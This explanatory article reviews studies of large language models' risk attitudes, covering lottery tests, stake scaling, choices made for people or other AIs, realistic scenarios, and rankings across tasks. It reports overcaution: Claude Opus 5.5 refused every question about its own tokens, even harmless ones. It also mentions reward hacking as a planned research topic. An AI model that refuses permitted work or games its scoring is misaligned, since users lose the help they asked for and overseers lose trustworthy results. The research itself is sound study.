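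A zero in the table can hide a real change in a model's indifference point. If a model switches sharply between 9 and 10, it scores about 9.5 whether its true indifference point is 9.1 or 9.9, so the ladder can miss a change of 0.8 tokens. For the rewritten prompts and added sentences, the table also leaves out the most extreme fifth of the results. One of the added sentences said that most people choose the certain amount in such questions. A model could have followed that hint, as GPT-4o followed reports of other people's choices, and still have a zero in the table.

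All these tests also used the same gamble, whose expected value is very easy to calculate. A model's estimates can shift quickly when the arithmetic is less clear, as Wang and colleagues found in tests where the model had to interpret verbal probabilities such as "likely".

### Stability through calculation

Mikaelson and colleagues argue that choosing by expected value has made newer models more consistent as well as more risk-neutral, because a calculation, unlike some judgements, gives the same answer however the question is worded. On this view, a steady score of 9.5 comes from a method the model applies to lotteries and need not reflect a lasting attitude to risk.

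The older OpenAI models were closer to risk neutral when they explained their reasoning than when they answered at once, and when they saw all the sure amounts together rather than separately. This gives some support to the idea that calculating moves a model toward neutrality, since explaining gives it room to calculate and a full list makes it easier to compare each amount with the result. These differences between conditions also made the older models' risk attitudes unstable.

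Mikaelson and colleagues used realistic stories to compare cases in which models chose cautiously for different reasons. In some, the bad outcome was only a lower number, such as less revenue or fewer trips, and small changes to the prompt moved the point at which the models switched options by 15% to 24% of the scale. In others, the bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, and that point moved by only 1% to 6%, even though the choices were equally far from expected value.

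A model can therefore be stable without maximising expected value. The researchers suggest that it needs a single clear rule, such as choosing the higher average or never risking a bridge closure. When the prompt does not settle which rule applies, the model decides again in each run, and a small change in wording can change the decision. They call this explanation tentative, and it rests on only three matched cases of each kind.

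The researchers also compared older and newer models from seven families by having two other models classify their written reasoning. They examined all 13,538 answers in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value, and a sample of the answers that followed expected value. The older models had usually calculated correctly. Miscalculation explained at most 5% of any model's lower-value choices, except in the GLM family from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. More often, the older models worked out the expected value but then chose based on the story instead.

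Among the answers that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for the newer GPT-5.6. If the written reasoning reflects how the models chose, newer models' choices were steadier because they more often followed the result of a calculation that older models could already do.

### From 10 dollars to 10 million

In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues changed only the size of the sums. The gamble had equal chances of paying half or one and a half times its expected value, from $5 or $15 at the lowest stake to $5 million or $15 million at the highest. The table shows roughly how far each model's certainty equivalent was below the gamble's expected value.

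| Model | Gamble worth $10 | Gamble worth $10 million | Sure amount as good as the $10 million gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | $9.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | $7.6 million |

Llama 4 Maverick and the small Qwen3-8B stayed within 4% of neutral at every stake.

A fixed coefficient of constant relative risk aversion, r, implies the same choices whatever the stakes, so no single value of r can describe the four models in the table. To fit Claude Sonnet 5, r would have to rise from about 0.7 at the lowest stake to about 1.9 at the highest.

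The result also limits the argument about calculation, because the models did not have to work out the gamble's expected value. The prompt stated that it was 10 million dollars and asked for reasoning before the answer, yet the models still accepted less. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that near-perfect stability on the token ladder is not enough to show that a model follows expected value as a general policy.

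The researchers suggest that the frontier models may have learned from human data that people become more cautious as stakes rise, or that alignment training makes them more careful about serious consequences. The falling value of each extra dollar could also explain some of this caution, since the first 5 million dollars would change almost anyone's life more than the next 10 million.

Two models looked neutral at every stake, but neither showed the same neutrality in a separate test with bare gambles in dollars. Llama 4 Maverick valued an even chance of $8 or nothing at about $3.40, 15% below its expected value, and an even chance of $400 or nothing at about $123, 38% below. Qwen3-8B's choices were too erratic to give a usable baseline. These gambles could pay nothing, which may have encouraged caution. The other prompt also supplied the expected value, which the models may have relied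 on.

GLM-5.2 was even more extreme. In the same test, it valued the 50% chance of $400 at only about $65, but on the ladder for a 50% chance of 20 tokens it scored a risk-neutral 9.50.

### Choosing for a person or another AI

Mikaelson and colleagues next told nine models that the tokens were for the model itself, a human user, or another language model. When choosing for others, a model had to estimate what they would prefer. Five models' certainty equivalents depended on who would receive the tokens.

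| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

The other four, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B, stayed between 9.46 and 9.64 whoever received the tokens.

All five models in the table were most cautious for a person, but Llama's difference may be trivial. A risk-neutral model would get Llama's scores of 10.44 and 9.58 if it usually gambled in a tie in one case and usually took the sure amount in the other. Kimi's and Opus 5's scores changed much more. For a person, they are close to the certainty equivalent of about 7.50 that Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters imply for the same gamble in dollars.

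The task was to estimate the beneficiary's preferences, so Kimi and Opus 5 may have predicted that people are risk-averse. That would be a sensible answer, but weak evidence of the models' own attitudes. GPT-5.6 looks more consistent because its scores were identical, but it may have ignored part of its instructions.

The researchers then described consequences for the tokens. For the models, more tokens meant more computing power or a stronger adjustment of future responses towards helpful behaviour. For a person, each token was worth 10 dollars. The models received none of this, so the experiment tested their reaction to the description. Of 42 usable comparisons with the plain ladder, 20 showed a reliable change, and in 18 of these the model became more cautious.

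When Opus 5 chose for itself, it switched 0.51 tokens earlier if tokens meant computing power and 1.06 earlier if they meant an adjustment to its behaviour. GPT-5.6's switch point did not change with any consequence. Gemini's changed only when tokens meant money for a person, coming 0.67 tokens earlier. Seven of the nine models were more cautious with a person's money than with their own plain tokens. The difference ranged from 0.27 tokens for Sonnet 5 to 1.42 for Kimi.

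The prompts did not state how much computing power or behavioural adjustment the tokens could be exchanged for. If 20 tokens bring less than twice the benefit of 10, a risk-neutral model should prefer a sure 10, and perhaps even a sure 9, to the gamble. Some of the added caution could therefore come from assumptions about the benefit rather than risk aversion.

### Pension funds and supervised machines

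For a more realistic test, Mikaelson and colleagues wrote 13 stories with even chances of a good and a bad outcome. Six were about human affairs, such as choosing crops in a drought or a treatment for a disease, and seven were about AI systems and their computing power, energy or user ratings. The researchers compared the model's choices in each story with its choices on gambles without a story that had a similar expected value and spread, to separate the effect of the story from that of its numbers.

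The stories had little effect on the choices of most of the frontier models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro each chose clearly differently in only one story, about a pension fund for teachers. In it, a risky fund would return either 12% or 2% a year for ten years, while a safe one offered a fixed return. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a fixed 5.5%, although the risky fund's average return was 7%.

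Because returns compound, the gap is larger than it appears from these percentages. After ten years, a dollar in the risky fund becomes either 1.12^10 = 3.11 dollars or 1.02^10 = 1.22 dollars. The average is about 2.16 dollars, the same as from a fixed 8% return, while a fixed 5.5% return produces only 1.71 dollars. The models' reasons were still sensible, because a pension fund owes its members fixed payments, so a shortfall can do more harm than an equally large surplus does good.

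Claude Opus 5 was the exception to the trend towards neutrality, as nine of the 13 stories made it more cautious than the bare numbers did. The largest change came in a story about how many decisions an AI system may make without human review. The risky arrangement allowed either 80 or 10 decisions out of every 100, an average of 45. In one run, Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 instead. Compared with a bare gamble, the story lowered Opus 5's switching point by 44% of the range between the two outcomes, or about 31 decisions per 100.

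This may not be risk aversion. In its reasoning, Opus 5 wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight could catch its mistakes. Someone who does not want more autonomy has no reason to gamble for it, whatever their attitude to risk. Offering the model a choice between a guaranteed 14 and a guaranteed 45 would help test this. If it still chose 14, risk aversion could not explain the choice, because neither option involves risk.

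Across the seven families, a story or a change of beneficiary shifted older models more often than newer ones, with clear shifts in 65 of 131 usable cases for the older models and 43 of 141 for the newer. The newer Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models treated nearly every scenario like a bare gamble. The Llama and GLM families did not follow this pattern, and their newer models were more cautious on bare gambles than their older ones.

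Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, could not be scored because it refused too often. It refused every question about its own tokens, even when the tokens had no consequence. Mikaelson and colleagues call this more extreme risk aversion in their introduction, but the details they report suggest that the model was reacting to wording. In the autonomy story, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the guaranteed option came first. A refusal is also not a choice of the guaranteed amount, so it gives no certainty equivalent.

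### A ranking of six models

Sun and colleagues studied how models act on the danger they perceive. If two triage nurses both let a patient wait, but one rates the danger at 20 out of 100 and the other at 70, the second is making the bolder decision. A model's decision alone therefore doesn't show whether it misjudged the danger or accepted it.

They therefore recorded both perceived danger and decisions for six models and 100 people. In the triage task, a simulated patient's condition changed over time, and the player rated the danger and then chose an urgency level. In the investment task, the player rated the market's risk and then divided money among three assets. The share put in the riskiest asset was the main measure of boldness. The drone task measured how often the player corrected for wind instead of pressing on towards the goal, and the player rated the danger only after the flight.

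The researchers sorted the decisions in each task into five categories, from 1 for the most cautious to 5 for the boldest. They fitted a curve for E(x), the expected category at a perceived danger of x, with x scaled from 0 to 1. A model's risk attitude is the curve's average height:

attitude = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

A higher score means bolder decisions at the same perceived danger. The table ranks the models from 1, the most cautious, to 6, the boldest.

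| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Max | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Triage | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Investment | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement among the three rankings (Kendall's W = 1.00), but only after leaving out Grok 4. With all six models, the ranks in the table give a W of about 0.62. The p-value rises from 0.017 to about 0.10 by the usual approximation, so the agreement is no longer statistically significant.

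Excluding a model after seeing the results is a weak basis for a general claim, but the other five kept the same order in all three tasks, which is hard to dismiss as luck. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so if the tasks were unrelated, the chance that two of them would repeat the order of the third is 1 in 14,400. Allowing for the exclusion of any one of the six models, the chance is still no higher than about 1 in 2,400. Something did carry over between tasks for these five models. The result gives less assurance about a seventh model, because Grok 4 was cautious in triage but took the most risk of all the models in the drone task.

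The models' stable ranking may reflect how they use the rating scale rather than their attitude to risk. If two models always make the same decisions but one habitually gives higher danger ratings, that model will look bolder at any given rating. Such a habit could easily persist from questions about patients to questions about markets and produce a stable ranking by itself. Comparing the models' decisions in identical situations, without their ratings, would show how much of the ranking remains.

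The models also differed in how consistent they were within a task. When Qwen3 Max rated the same drone environment repeatedly, the standard deviation of its ratings was about half their average, yet it kept its place among the five. Claude Sonnet 4.5's drone ratings did not vary at all. Grok 4's decisions were the least predictable. In triage, it made its most common choice at a given level of perceived danger only 66% of the time, compared with at least 91% for the other five.

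Sun and colleagues also found that people's attitudes covered a wide range while the models' clustered in a narrow band, which they attribute to alignment training. But six models would be unlikely to cover as wide a range as 100 people, and the study did not compare models before and after that training. In the University of Florida's *AI with attitude?* (2026), Eric Jing Du, who leads the group, says follow-up work found significant differences between models before and after training on human feedback. Du also mentions large variation among models, similar to that among people, which seems to conflict with the earlier claim of a narrow band.

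### Rankings can hold while levels move

The two studies can both be right because they compare different things. Sun and colleagues asked whether one model consistently takes more risk than another, while Mikaelson and colleagues measured how far each model's choices depart from expected value. If every model becomes more cautious as the stakes rise, their ranking can stay the same even though each model's risk attitude has changed.

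In the experiment with growing sums of money, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol was the least cautious of the four frontier models in the table at both 10 dollars and 10 million dollars, and Claude Sonnet 5 was the most cautious. But each model's level of caution changed between the two stakes. A user could therefore have relied on the small bets to pick the least cautious of the four, but not to find a risk-neutral manager for 10 million dollars.

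Rankings do not always carry over either. Sonnet 5 was more cautious than Opus 5 at both ends of that experiment, but on the token ladder Sonnet 5 was neutral and Opus 5 slightly cautious. The realistic stories widened this difference. Rankings are also of little use when several models have the same score, which often happens near expected value.

In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play Texas Hold'em, first against copies of themselves and then all at the same table. Against copies of themselves, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro voluntarily entered about 18% to 23% of hands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro entered more, and GPT-5.4 entered about 45%. At the shared table, four of the models changed little, but GPT-5.4 became even bolder and Gemini even more cautious.

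The researchers then raised the larger of the two forced bets in steps from 10 to 200 chips, while each player still started with 1,000. Five of the six models entered fewer hands. Claude's participation fell by almost 5 percentage points per step and GPT-5.4's by about 2, while Gemini's barely changed. GPT-5.4 would have remained the boldest, since its participation started far above the others' and fell less than that of its nearest rivals, but the order of the other models could have changed.

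Poker is an imperfect measure of risk attitude, because a player may enter many hands out of confidence, poor judgement or a correct reading of the opponents. GPT-5.4 won about 31% of hands at the mixed table and Gemini only 8%, so entering more hands did not simply mean taking bad risks. The ranking only partly matches that of Sun and colleagues. OpenAI's model was at or near the bold end in both studies, but Anthropic's was among the most cautious in one and in the middle in the other. The studies used different model versions as well as different tasks, so it is unclear which caused the mismatch.

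Ouyang and colleagues also describe the risk preferences of their 50 models as stable, and report that caution from alignment training persists when prompts encourage risk-taking. This again concerns differences between models, and a model can remain more cautious than others while its own level of caution changes.

Sun and colleagues tested none of the models that Mikaelson and colleagues did, so nobody can check whether a model that kept its rank in one study also kept its level in the other. Neither group tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which are among the strongest public models of December 2026. The unusual behaviour of Grok 4 and Opus 5, and the refusals of Opus 5.5, are good reasons not to assume that newer models will behave like earlier ones.

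### From lotteries to real work

Neither study shows that choices between lotteries predict what an agent does in real work. An agent that repairs software or manages a budget is rarely given two labelled options with stated odds. It has to notice that an action is risky, estimate the danger and decide whether to gather more information first. The drone task includes some of this, but in a small simulated grid with no consequences outside it.

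Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge the gap and plan to study whether their risk profiles predict behaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. Their current gambles are also limited to even odds, whereas many serious risks in real work involve a small chance of a very bad outcome. A model that calculates well at 50% might still underestimate or overestimate a 1 in 1,000 danger.

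Research on other kinds of preference gives reason to doubt that risk attitudes carry over. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models chose between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries or policies. A ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicted about 94% of the rest, so the choices were very consistent. But the study reports a gap between such preferences and the models' behaviour.

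*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in games. It estimated models' preferences from their answers to direct questions, then used those preferences to predict how the models would play the final round of each game, when a player has no later moves to plan for. The predictions erred most consistently on how much money the model itself would receive, which is also what most lottery tests measure.

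These two studies are only indirect evidence because they test preferences between outcomes, not attitudes to risk. A direct test could give models with known scores on the token ladder ordinary programming work in which they must choose between a quick but irreversible command and a slower, safer one. If the ladder measures a general attitude to risk, the models that accept fewer tokens in exchange for certainty should also choose the irreversible command less often.
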